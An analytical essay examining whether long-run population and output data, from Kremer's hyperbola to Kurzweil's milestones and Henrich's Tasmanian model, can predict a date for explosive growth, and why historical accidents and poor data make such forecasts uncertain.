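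Studies of productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, lend the era view some support. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount changes only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also find strong evidence for constant amounts across countries and periods. A constant yearly addition corresponds to a B of −1, so the growth rate would rise at the breaks and fall between them. These studies cover only productivity, and total output also depends on the number of people and machines.

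### The spread of farming

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to estimate population in the centuries before written records. Larger populations leave more bone, charcoal and other datable material, so a rise in the number of finds dated to a given century suggests a rise in population.

The studies of this kind that Garfinkel collected tend to show that each region's surge began when intensive farming started there, in different millennia in different places. That looks more like a series of local surges than one gradual worldwide rise. The adoption of farming can also explain such a surge without a local build-up of inventors. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay and agreed that accelerations may be best seen as episodes. His own earlier test had shown that output in 1820 was surprisingly high for a smooth trend.

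After the surge, growth didn't settle at a steady farming rate either. Stephen Shennan, Sean Downey and their colleagues gathered more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates from 12 parts of Neolithic Europe, according to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*. They found large booms and busts, though many scientists had assumed farming would protect people from such swings. That pattern fits an exponential no better than a hyperbola.

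Christiano distrusts the method for this purpose. People who take up farming also change what they make and leave behind, so the number of finds could rise even if the population didn't. He also suspects that researchers may date the start of "intensive" farming by the surge it is meant to explain. Garfinkel doesn't know how far this is true, and he gives a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for deciding between the two views.

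He also doubts, more broadly, that one variable, a few fixed parameters and some random noise could describe 10,000 years of growth. For much of the forager era, human evolution may have been the main driver of growth. Farmers grew richer by accumulating land, animals and crops, which wandering bands could hardly do. Deliberate research played almost no part until the industrial era. He therefore prefers a messier alternative to the hyperbola than Hanson's, with irregular growth within each era and a rough limit on its speed.

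The objection is good, but it makes prediction harder on any view. Christiano replied that if accelerations come from causes nobody can specify in advance, we are left expecting another at some unknown time. Garfinkel agreed that this position, which claims less knowledge, might be right.

### Why industry began in Britain

According to Garfinkel, most prominent economic historians think the Industrial Revolution needs its own explanation, and they describe it as a rare combination of circumstances. If growth was bound to speed up around 1800, such an explanation would hardly be needed.

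The historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and plentiful coal made them cheap to run. Jobs in manufacturing and commerce also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions made organised research profitable, perhaps for the first time, and innovation could then sustain growth that trade alone could not. A country with cheap labour and expensive fuel would have had much less reason to build the same machines.

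Other historians emphasise energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or carry it elsewhere. This loosely limited output per person, however many people there were. Joel Mokyr emphasises the growth of useful knowledge, especially science, which did far more for growth after industrialisation than before. Others point to secure property, larger markets and competition among Europe's many states.

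China is the hardest case for the population view. It had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similar technology, yet historians usually credit it with negligible technical progress during the Industrial Revolution. Its population surged in the eighteenth century, but largely because crops from the Americas grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by a quarter. The two Koreas similarly illustrate the importance of institutions. For much of their history, the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's, a gap that population doesn't explain.

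Roodman answers that economists' "technology" already includes institutions and culture, since both affect how much a society gets from its resources. A larger population may also mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the ones that work. Garfinkel remains doubtful because he doesn't see institutional change as an accumulation of ideas.

The historians' list is also a problem because it is long. If growth depends on seven conditions, Christiano argues, it should change gradually as each one changes, unless something makes them all change together. Allen's chain could explain why they would, because each link helps bring about the next. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the debate, sees growth as a series of limited gains. The tractor, for example, stops adding to growth once every farm that needs one has one. Growth looks exponential when such gains follow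 one another closely, and stagnant when they are far apart.

I think the Chinese case is strong evidence against predicting a country's inventiveness from its population, but weaker evidence against the same claim about the world, since Britain could use discoveries made elsewhere. Even so, world population isn't enough to predict a date. Christiano thinks China might well have had its own burst of innovation within another 500 years or so, and he regards a delay of that size as ordinary noise. It may be ordinary on a scale of 10,000 years, but it would make a prediction of the century badly wrong.

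### Where the ancient figures come from

Both sides fit their curves to much the same data. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC onwards come mostly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economist Angus Maddison, whose long-run series many researchers use, also relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500 (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

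*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones estimated the populations in their atlas. They were frank about their methods, and joked that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet give populations back to 400 BC. They admit that their early figures for Poland rest only on general ideas about likely densities. Austria gains exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. For 35% of countries, the atlas shows the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

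The population figure for the year 1 matters most. McEvedy and Jones defended theirs partly by arguing that it fitted the exponential curve they believed population had followed, so using it to find out which curve population followed is circular.

A moderate error there could also reverse the result. In Kremer's figures, population grew 2.5-fold between the year 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, but it grew about 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If the true figure for the year 1 were 50% higher, at 255 million, the later growth rate would imply a 30-fold rise over those 10,000 years. The actual rise would be 64-fold, so growth would have slowed down.

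Kremer defended the early population figures by assuming that their errors were random. But Guinnane shows that McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures by rule and filled gaps with their own ideas about growth. These practices don't clearly favour the hyperbola. McEvedy and Jones believed growth had been roughly constant until the late Middle Ages, so their figures could make the farming era look more like one of Hanson's exponentials than it was.

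Output figures give no independent check. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated early output from population by assuming a relation between population growth and income per person. His preferred series also includes a factor of four for better products since 1800, which Hanson called "somewhat arbitrary" in a passage quoted in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list message from 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's figures without that factor and concludes that the economy's growth rate rises roughly in line with its size, whereas Hanson had found separate eras in nearly the same data.

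### Nielsen's three hyperbolas

*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) combines the two pictures. Nielsen plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when B is 1, and found three such lines, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200, and from 1400 to 1950. Interruptions separate the lines, and population has been moving away from the third since about 1950.

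Each line reaches zero at a blow-up date, which Nielsen's fitted numbers imply is about AD 103 for the first line, 2013 for the second and 2037 for the third. Someone in 500 BC with perfect data and the right equation would have expected the blow-up in about six centuries. But over the next thousand years population moved to a much slower curve, which made the date about 1,900 years later.

The medieval interruption moved the blow-up date far less, by only 24 years, because population afterwards followed a slightly faster curve. Nielsen links the interruption to five disasters between 1260 and 1369, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, with a combined death toll of about 89 million.

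Nielsen concludes that the Industrial Revolution caused no takeoff, because population followed the same trend throughout it. That is a fair reading of his graph, but the graph shows only population. Industrialisation could have changed how economies grew, and how rich people became, without changing the population trend.

Nielsen also calls the data since the year 1 exceptionally good, because separate estimates mostly agree to within 10%. But according to Guinnane, McEvedy and Jones said that their world totals matched earlier ones largely because of how they were constructed. Nielsen himself allows errors of around 30% for the year 1, which falls in the middle of his largest interruption. Bad figures may therefore explain part of his 1,900-year shift.

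### What rough data can still show

Some conclusions hold even if the population estimates contain very large errors. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year on average between 10,000 BC and 1500. If the estimate for 10,000 BC were ten times too high or too low, the average would still lie between 0.02% and 0.06%. Growth in the 1960s was about 2% a year, at least thirty times as fast. Garfinkel is also confident that population grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500.

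Growth has therefore sped up enormously since farming began, and on average B has been above zero. The data cannot show whether growth was already speeding up between 10,000 BC and 1500, or whether it rose gradually or in steps. The evidence for the forager era is even worse. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on that era "pretty poor", although he thinks recent archaeology supports his prediction of a smooth change from foraging to farming.

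Bad data affects predicted dates most. A blow-up date needs a precise value of B, and Hanson's forecasts need precise starting dates for eras whose beginnings nobody recorded. The case that another speedup is possible depends less on good data. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky still considers the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. Garfinkel prefers the era view but points out that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more jump.

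## Whether historical accidents cancel out or leave the date open

Even with perfect population figures, forecasting the date would be difficult, because history is full of accidents that no growth equation includes. An epidemic can set growth back, and a lucky invention can speed it up. Some writers think these accidents matter little in the long run because growth returns to its old path. Others think that an accident can move the date by centuries, or that nobody can forecast a history that depends on discoveries.

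### The same date from every century

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander makes the boldest claim for the view that accidents cancel out. He writes that until 1960, economic growth followed a nearly straight line towards the early twenty-first century, and the predicted date never varied by more than a century or two. An economist in ancient Egypt, Rome, medieval Burgundy or Victorian England could have found that date with modern methods. If so, neither the fall of Rome nor the Black Death changed it much.

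Kremer's population figures allow a rough check. When B is 1, two population estimates are enough to find the blow-up date. The rise from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 gives a date around AD 240. The rise from 170 million to 425 million in 1500 gives a date around 2500. Only the modern rise, from 425 million to 3.02 billion in 1960, gives a date near the present, about 2035. Alexander's graph shows output instead of population, but the estimates of ancient output come largely from population.

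The design of the graph makes the dates seem to agree better than they do. Its horizontal axis counts years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. In 3000 BC, the year 2020 was about 5,000 years away and the year 2220 about 5,200, a difference of only 4%, which is too small to see on such a graph. Alexander calls the choice of 2020 arbitrary and says that the pattern looks similar with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis. That version avoids the problem and supports the claim that larger economies grew faster, but calculating a date from it would still require precise values for B and the growth rate.

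Those values would have to be very precise. Suppose the Egyptian lived 4,000 years before the blow-up and knew that B was exactly 1. To predict the date to within 200 years, he would have to distinguish a population that grew by 25 people per 100,000 each year from one that grew by 24.

### Kurzweil's smooth curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar claim about technology. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes a graph of the computing power a dollar could buy, starting with the machines used for the American census of 1890. It rose about a trillion-fold in a century, and he sees no trace of the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War in the curve. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2005), the dot-com crash doesn't show up in his curve of American online sales either.

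In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also writes that after a recession the whole economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. That is plausible for the Depression, which closed factories and put people out of work but didn't erase what engineers knew. An economy that lost that knowledge might not recover as fully.

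A logarithmic chart that covers a trillion-fold rise can also hide a long delay. If computers double in power every two years, a four-year delay leaves them a quarter as powerful as they would have been, a gap that takes up a twentieth of the chart's height. If the doublings then continue at their old pace, computers stay four years behind, but the line looks almost as straight as before. Wars can also both slow and speed up progress. The Second World War disrupted civilian research but led governments to fund some of the first electronic computers, so a smooth curve may combine a loss with a gain of similar size.

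The choice of technologies matters too. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit his law and left out those that didn't. The review would be stronger if it named some exceptions, but they are easy to find. Airliners, for instance, fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s.

Kurzweil's preferred equations have no blow-up date. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which together give exponential growth. Adding exponentially growing spending on computers produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. It eventually outruns every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also considers equations that reach infinity, but Kurzweil sets them aside because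 matter and energy seem finite. His date of 2045 therefore marks when machine intelligence reaches a level that he thinks would transform the world, and choosing a different level would give a different date.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the Internet

Other writers date the blow-up by counting turning points instead of people or computers. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed two lists of such milestones. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the first, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and Kurzweil used it in his book. Another physicist, Alexander Panov, compiled the second. Korotayev measured the pace of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years until the next. For Modis's list, the best fit was

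milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Panov's list gave nearly the same equation, with a blow-up in 2027. The two men used no source in common, and only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Each equation still accounted for 99.9% of the variation. Because the 1960 population curve ends at almost the same time, Korotayev concludes that one simple regularity has governed change on Earth for billions of years.

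Since 2.054 is close to 2, the equation means that each new milestone arrives when about half the time left until 2029 has passed. On Modis's list, the share that passes actually ranges from about a third to three quarters. The fit is still 99.9% because the time left falls from 10 billion years to a few decades, so the gaps have to shrink enormously too. Even if each gap took a random share of the time left, anywhere from a fifth to four fifths, the equation would account for over 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

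A good fit over billions of years also does little to narrow down the date, because moving the blow-up by a century barely changes the fit for dinosaurs or stone tools. The date depends on the last few milestones. Under the halving rule, it can be estimated from a single gap by doubling the gap and adding it to the date of the earlier milestone. Modis places Greek democracy at about 437 BC and the fall of Rome at about AD 560, which gives a blow-up around 1560. The next gap, from the fall of Rome to the Renaissance at about 1461, gives 2360, eight centuries later.

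Modis, who compiled the first list, doesn't believe in the singularity either. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he is candid about his data. He drew 302 milestones from 15 timelines. One timeline had no dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the rest came from a biology professor's class assignment posted on the Internet.

He also suggests that the speedup might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. When an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook in his list, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. Observers in any century would have this bias, so a Roman would have listed many Roman events and found a blow-up soon after his own time. Modis and Panov both wrote around the year 2000, so they could share the bias without sharing any sources.

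Modis prefers an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, and differ by 15% only once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, but they give very different forecasts for his milestones. The exponential fit put the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

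The exponential extrapolation has failed, because change did not become infinite in 2023. This doesn't show that the S-curve is right, since many other curves also stay finite, and the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to its ceiling. Modis got a ceiling of no more than about 10 billion when he fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, but 1.75 trillion when he used data since the time of Christ. Korotayev accepts that past growth was hyperbolic but thinks a long slowdown will probably begin around 2029.

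### When two people make the same discovery

Simultaneous discoveries are better evidence that some accidents don't matter. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had died in childhood, the world would probably still have had a telephone in 1876.

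*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives further examples. Three mathematicians have a claim to inventing logarithms, two scientists independently predicted Neptune in 1846, and rival chemists liquefied oxygen within about a month of each other.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that cases of independent discovery make discoveries look "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Kelly (2010) considers the stronger idea that if history ran again, the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton to support the claim that inventors are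 largely interchangeable.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy objects that lists of examples show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is would also require counting the discoveries that only one person made.

Suppose that people find ideas independently, and that each available idea has an average of one discoverer within 20 years. In that time, about 37% of the ideas will have no discoverer, 37% will have exactly one, and 26% will have two or more. Such a world could have hundreds of famous simultaneous discoveries, and many other ideas would still arrive decades late. If twice as many researchers were looking, the share that nobody found would fall to about 14%. A larger research population therefore makes discovery less dependent on any one person, so the death of a single thinker probably mattered more in antiquity than it does now.

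Some real inventions seem to have arrived late. In another essay on (Roughly) Daily, Potter discusses the maser, a forerunner of the laser. The science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

Merton's two conditions also limit what we can infer about the date from simultaneous discovery. Bell and Gray both relied on the telegraph and on the same knowledge of electricity. If a catastrophe had delayed the telegraph by 50 years, their successors might have reached the patent office 50 years late, still only hours apart. Having rivals at work makes an invention less dependent on any one inventor, but a disaster that sets them all back can still delay it.

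### Why many accidents need not cancel

Under exponential growth, good and bad accidents largely cancel if they are numerous and unrelated. Suppose an economy has to double 20 times, and accidents make the length of each doubling vary by 20%. Long and short doublings offset one another, so the total time varies by only about 4.5%.

Accidents cancel out much less under hyperbolic growth. When B is 1, the next doubling takes half of all the remaining time, the one after that takes a quarter, and so on. If the length of each doubling again varies by 20%, the total varies by nearly 12%, even with infinitely many doublings, because the later ones are too short to make up for an early delay. With 4,000 years to go, the typical error would be about 460 years. This is the scatter, the spread of blow-up dates across alternative histories that follow the same underlying trend.

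The calculation assumes that each doubling's luck is independent of the last. If societies regrow quickly after a disaster, a fast period tends to follow a slow one and the scatter is smaller. If one disaster makes the next more likely, the scatter is larger. Whether accidents cancel out therefore depends on how well societies recover from them, not only on how many there are.

### Popper's argument

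The philosopher Karl Popper had a more fundamental objection to forecasting history, whether or not societies recover. He set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
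4. Therefore no theory of historical development can support predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, the attempt to find laws that reveal where history is going, has a mistaken aim.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Popper defended it by arguing that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. If someone could state next year's theory and the grounds for it now, the theory would already have been discovered. He thought this applied to machines as well as people, because no predictor can work out its own future results ahead of time. He still allowed some social forecasts, such as an economist's claim that a policy will have a certain effect.

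The reasoning works well for the content of discoveries but doesn't obviously apply to their rate. A physicist can predict how many atoms in a lump of radium will decay in the next hour without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster might predict how many patents inventors will file next year without being able to describe a single invention. The population view requires only this kind of forecast. Kremer's equation gives a growth rate for technology but doesn't specify whether the next advance will be a plough or a vaccine.

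However, some discoveries change the rate of later discovery. A better plough in the Malthusian world fed more potential inventors, while modern contraception helped people have fewer children. A machine that could do research would change the rate far more than most inventions do. To predict when the rate will change, a forecaster would need to know which discovery will change it and how hard that discovery is to make. That requires knowing the content of a future discovery, which Popper argued we can't do.

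His argument therefore allows a conditional forecast, such as a blow-up in 2026 if growth keeps depending on population as it has so far. But it also gives a good reason to doubt that condition, especially for an intelligence explosion, which would begin with inventions that change how research works.

Popper warned in the same book that a trend is not a law. He used population growth as his example and wrote that a trend that has lasted for hundreds or thousands of years may change within a decade. Von Foerster and his colleagues published their forecast three years later, and within about a decade the growth rate of world population had stopped rising.

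### Armstrong's test

Popper's argument applies to forecasts in general. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, proposed the counterfactual resiliency test to compare individual forecasts. It is meant for those that extend a past trend without explaining its cause.

In the test, people try to imagine a different history that fits everything they know about biology, economics and so on. They can change the past trend, and therefore the forecast, without changing the real date of the event, or change the date without changing the trend. If either kind of history is easy to imagine, the trend probably contains little information about the date.

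Armstrong thinks Hanson's forecast of the next growth era fails because it relies on the dates and growth rates of earlier eras. Those could have been different without any obvious change in how hard it is to build an artificial mind. For example, a different climate or more nutritious wild crops could have changed when farming began. Armstrong also imagines an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, which had mathematicians and simple steam devices.

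He also imagines the opposite change, in which humans descended from a hibernating species. Their brains might then have been easy to preserve, slice and copy into software, perhaps as early as the 1960s. The economic record up to that point could have been the same, so Hanson's method would have given the same forecast and been wrong.

Armstrong argues that Kurzweil's milestones fail in a similar way, because they include billions of years of evolution, which asteroids and drifting continents could have sped up or slowed down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, holds up much better. Armstrong considers Intel going bankrupt, a missing chip design and weaker demand for computers, and finds no small change that would clearly have ended the trend.

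Critics of the test reply that a history can be easy to imagine and still be impossible, as with the Greek steam engine. Early engines burned so much fuel that animals walking in a circle were often a cheaper source of power. A Greek city might have needed cheap coal, better metalworking and expensive labour before an engine was worth building, and by then it would have had a different economy. The date of farming would have been even harder to change, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years. The end of the last ice age may have made farming possible in many places at once. In that case the climate set the date, and nobody could have predicted it from population size alone.

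Armstrong admits that the test is informal. It also favours trends whose causes nobody understands, since it is hard to say what would break them. An asteroid in 1985 would certainly have ended Moore's law, but he considered only gentler accidents in that case. The law's rate was also less stable than its reputation suggests. Modis notes that Gordon Moore's 1965 version had transistor counts doubling every year, and that Moore changed this to every two years in 1975. Over 20 years, the first rate implies a million-fold rise and the second a thousand-fold rise. Growth remained exponential, but a date predicted from the 1965 rate would have been badly wrong.

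The test is useful even when people disagree about what is possible, because they have to say what they think causes the trend. The population view does better on this test than Kurzweil's milestones, since it has a causal explanation. If a plague permanently halved the number of researchers, Kremer's model would give a later date. But the second part of Armstrong's test is still a problem for anyone who treats that date as a forecast of AI. Human brains could have been much easier or much harder to imitate without any change in past population, so we can't infer the difficulty of AI from the population record.

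### Two almost identical histories

Even if we knew the causes and no accidents occurred, a tiny difference at the start could change the outcome. Roodman shows this with the two simulations, one of which ended in an explosion around 1800 and the other in permanent poverty. His model has four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. Each gains from the share of output that people reinvest in it and loses a fixed percentage every year. Capital loses 3% as machines wear out, population and skills lose 2% each, and technology loses 0.1% as people forget things.

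If output is large enough to replace these losses, the inputs grow and output rises, leaving more to reinvest. Otherwise the inputs shrink, leaving less to reinvest the next year. The two simulations contain no random events, and the threshold between escape and poverty lies between their starting values, 0.03117 and 0.03107.

Roodman chose the numbers to produce this contrast. He picked the higher value so that the economy would escape and explode around 1800, and he joked about the appearance of realism. An economy that started well above the threshold would also explode, but a 0.3% difference would then hardly affect the date.

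Close to the threshold, gains and losses almost balance, so growth takes a long time to become noticeable. With Roodman's parameters, halving an already small distance above the threshold adds roughly two centuries to the wait. A small change at the start can therefore cause a long delay without preventing the explosion.

The simulations show that such sensitivity is possible, but not that human history was ever so close to permanent stagnation. Roodman's model has a single world economy, which either escapes stagnation or doesn't. The real world of 10,000 BC had millions of people in many separate groups, and farming began in several of them. If one region had declined, another could still have grown, and its ideas could later have spread. That makes permanent stagnation less likely than in the model, although a delay of centuries remains possible.

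### Four sources of unpredictability

People who say the date is unpredictable may have different problems in mind. The simplest is that a forecaster with poor estimates of B or the growth rate can't find the date, even if there is a single date to find. The Egyptian economist had this problem, and better data would have helped him.

However well we estimate B, we can't predict when the next epidemic or other random shock will arrive. The best possible forecast is therefore a range of dates, as in Li and colleagues' model of AI research.

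Sensitivity to starting conditions involves no chance, so a perfect measurement would remove the uncertainty it causes. But near a threshold, the measurement must be very precise. If Roodman's economy starts 0.1% above the threshold, predicting the date to within a century requires measuring the starting point to within about 0.03%. Sensitivity also amplifies shocks. A bad harvest that a secure economy would soon recover from could push a fragile one below the threshold.

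The last source is people's reaction to the forecast itself. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. His example was a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believed it would sell on the third day, so prices would fall a day early and the forecast would be wrong. A forecast can also help make itself true. Chip companies used Moore's law to plan their products, and each had reason to keep up because it expected its rivals to.

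Societies also respond to harm that nobody forecast. Modis points out that American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades from the mid-1920s, despite a huge increase in cars. He thinks societies restrain dangerous trends without anyone planning it. A modeller could include this response as an ordinary feedback, because it depends on deaths that have already happened. A response to a forecast is harder to include, because correcting the forecast to account for it may change people's behaviour again.

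The 1960 population forecast came with a plea to have fewer children, but the warning probably had little to do with the fall in birth rates that followed. Modis gives most of the credit to rising living standards, and notes that only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control nationwide by law. Billions of parents decided separately how many children to have, and few of them had read *Science*. A forecast about a technology that a handful of companies control could have a much larger effect, because its readers may include the people who decide how fast to proceed.

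## Evidence on whether more researchers mean faster discovery

Every date taken from a population curve assumes that more people make discoveries faster. World population totals are a poor test of this assumption. Collins points out in *More people, more ideas* that in a Malthusian world, population rises to match technology, wherever the technology comes from, so the two would move together even if the number of inventors made no difference. He adds that human brains reached their modern size only in the last 100,000 years or so, which makes the inventors at the start of Kremer's million-year record very different from those at the end. A better test would compare populations of different sizes that started with the same tools and then had no contact.

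### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer found something close to that test. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. He assumed that all five regions began with the same technology and population density, so the larger regions began with more people. His model predicts that by 1500 the larger regions would have better technology and denser populations.

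| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | none given |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but lagged behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

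Those odds are good evidence against luck, but no evidence against another cause that also goes with land area. One obvious candidate is that a large continent has more wild species to choose from. Eurasia had more than 30 large-seeded grasses, while Central and South America had about seven between them. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so a crop could spread a long way without leaving its climate. With only five regions, no statistical method can separate the effect of having more people from the effect of having more useful plants and animals.

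The last column of the table is a harder test than the ranking. Kremer chose the value of inventiveness per person that gives the Old World its actual density, then used it to calculate the other regions' densities. The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would hardly grow in 11,500 years, but its density for the Americas is more than six times too low. If he starts with more people in 10,000 BC and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2, much closer to the actual density.

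The same numbers give each region its own blow-up date, because the remaining time is inversely proportional to population when B is 1. The Old World would have reached infinity around 1570 and the Americas around AD 15,300, while Tasmania would have needed some 14 million years. The first date passed without a blow-up, and the second seems far too late for people who had built cities by AD 400. The regions are decent evidence that a larger population helps, but they don't support a link as strong as the one in Kremer's simplest model.

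### Africa's early lead

In *Population and Technology*, a draft marked as very preliminary, Birchenall (2007) looks for a case where the larger population fell behind. He argues that most people lived in sub-Saharan Africa for most of human history, but farming began there last.

Birchenall uses genetic diversity to estimate past population sizes. A large population accumulates more mutations, while one that shrinks to a few survivors loses most of its diversity. In the simplest model, genetic diversity is roughly twice the mutation rate times the size of the breeding population. Africans today are the most genetically diverse people in the world. One estimate he cites implies that, before farming, 73 of every 100 people lived in Africa, 18 in Europe and 9 in East Asia. By his dates, however, farming began 10,000 years ago in the Near East, 8,500 years ago in China, 4,750 years ago in Mexico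 and only 4,000 years ago in sub-Saharan Africa.

This counts against the population view, but the genetic evidence is ambiguous. Genetic diversity increases with a population's age as well as its size, and Africa's population is the oldest. Birchenall accepts that current methods can't separate the two effects. The breeding population that geneticists estimate can also differ greatly from the actual number of people, for example if local groups often died out and others resettled their land.

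Birchenall then compares sub-Saharan Africa with South and Central America after farming began. The two regions are similar in area, run mainly from north to south, and had few animals worth domesticating. By 1500, sub-Saharan Africa had two to three times as many people, depending on the estimate. Birchenall measures technological sophistication by the number of cities with more than 20,000 people. In 1500 sub-Saharan Africa had 24 and South and Central America had 16, which contradicts his argument. He gets the opposite result by counting only the eight African cities he considers indigenous and attributing the rest to Muslim influence or to trade through the Nile and the Indian Ocean. That division is hard to defend, since a trading city also depends on local farmers, builders and rulers.

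Birchenall argues that people who are very good at one way of living have little to gain from a new one that works badly at first. Skilled hunters had less reason to farm, and successful farming societies had less reason to industrialise. He notes that industry began in Europe, which had not invented farming itself. If he is right, a large population may improve its existing methods faster, while the next big change starts somewhere else. This matters for forecasting when that change will first happen anywhere in the world, because its timing may have little to do with the number of people working on the old methods.

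### How small groups lose skills

The people of Tasmania seem to have lost technology. Archaeologists have found old bone tools there, but the Tasmanians whom Europeans met didn't make any. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation that doesn't assume Tasmanians differed in ability from anyone else.

In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Copying is difficult, so most people end up worse than the person they copied. But results vary, and occasionally a learner makes a lucky mistake or has a good idea and does better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If N is the number of learners, a is the typical loss in copying and b is how much results vary, then

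average change in skill per generation = b · (ln N + 0.577) − a.

A skill survives only if N is large enough to make this positive. If a is five times b, as it might be for a simple skill, about 83 people are enough. If a is nine times b, the skill needs about 4,550 people, and a smaller group gradually loses it. Rising seas could therefore have made Tasmanians lose their most difficult skills just by cutting the island's few thousand people off from the mainland.

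Henrich's model, often cited in support of the population view, implies a much weaker link between population and progress than Kremer's. The change in skill depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount. For the harder skill in the example, going from one million learners to two million speeds up improvement by only about 13%, whereas in Kremer's simplest model the same increase would double the growth rate of technology. If technology's growth rate rose only with the logarithm of population, growth would still accelerate, but it would never reach infinity at a finite date.

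In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shore-gathering tools in ten island societies with much shared ancestry and similar surroundings. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across all ten, a doubling of population was associated with about 20% more kinds of tool, and the relation holds without Hawaii. Contact with other islands mattered too, since four of the five societies that were often in touch with others had more kinds of tool than their population alone would predict.

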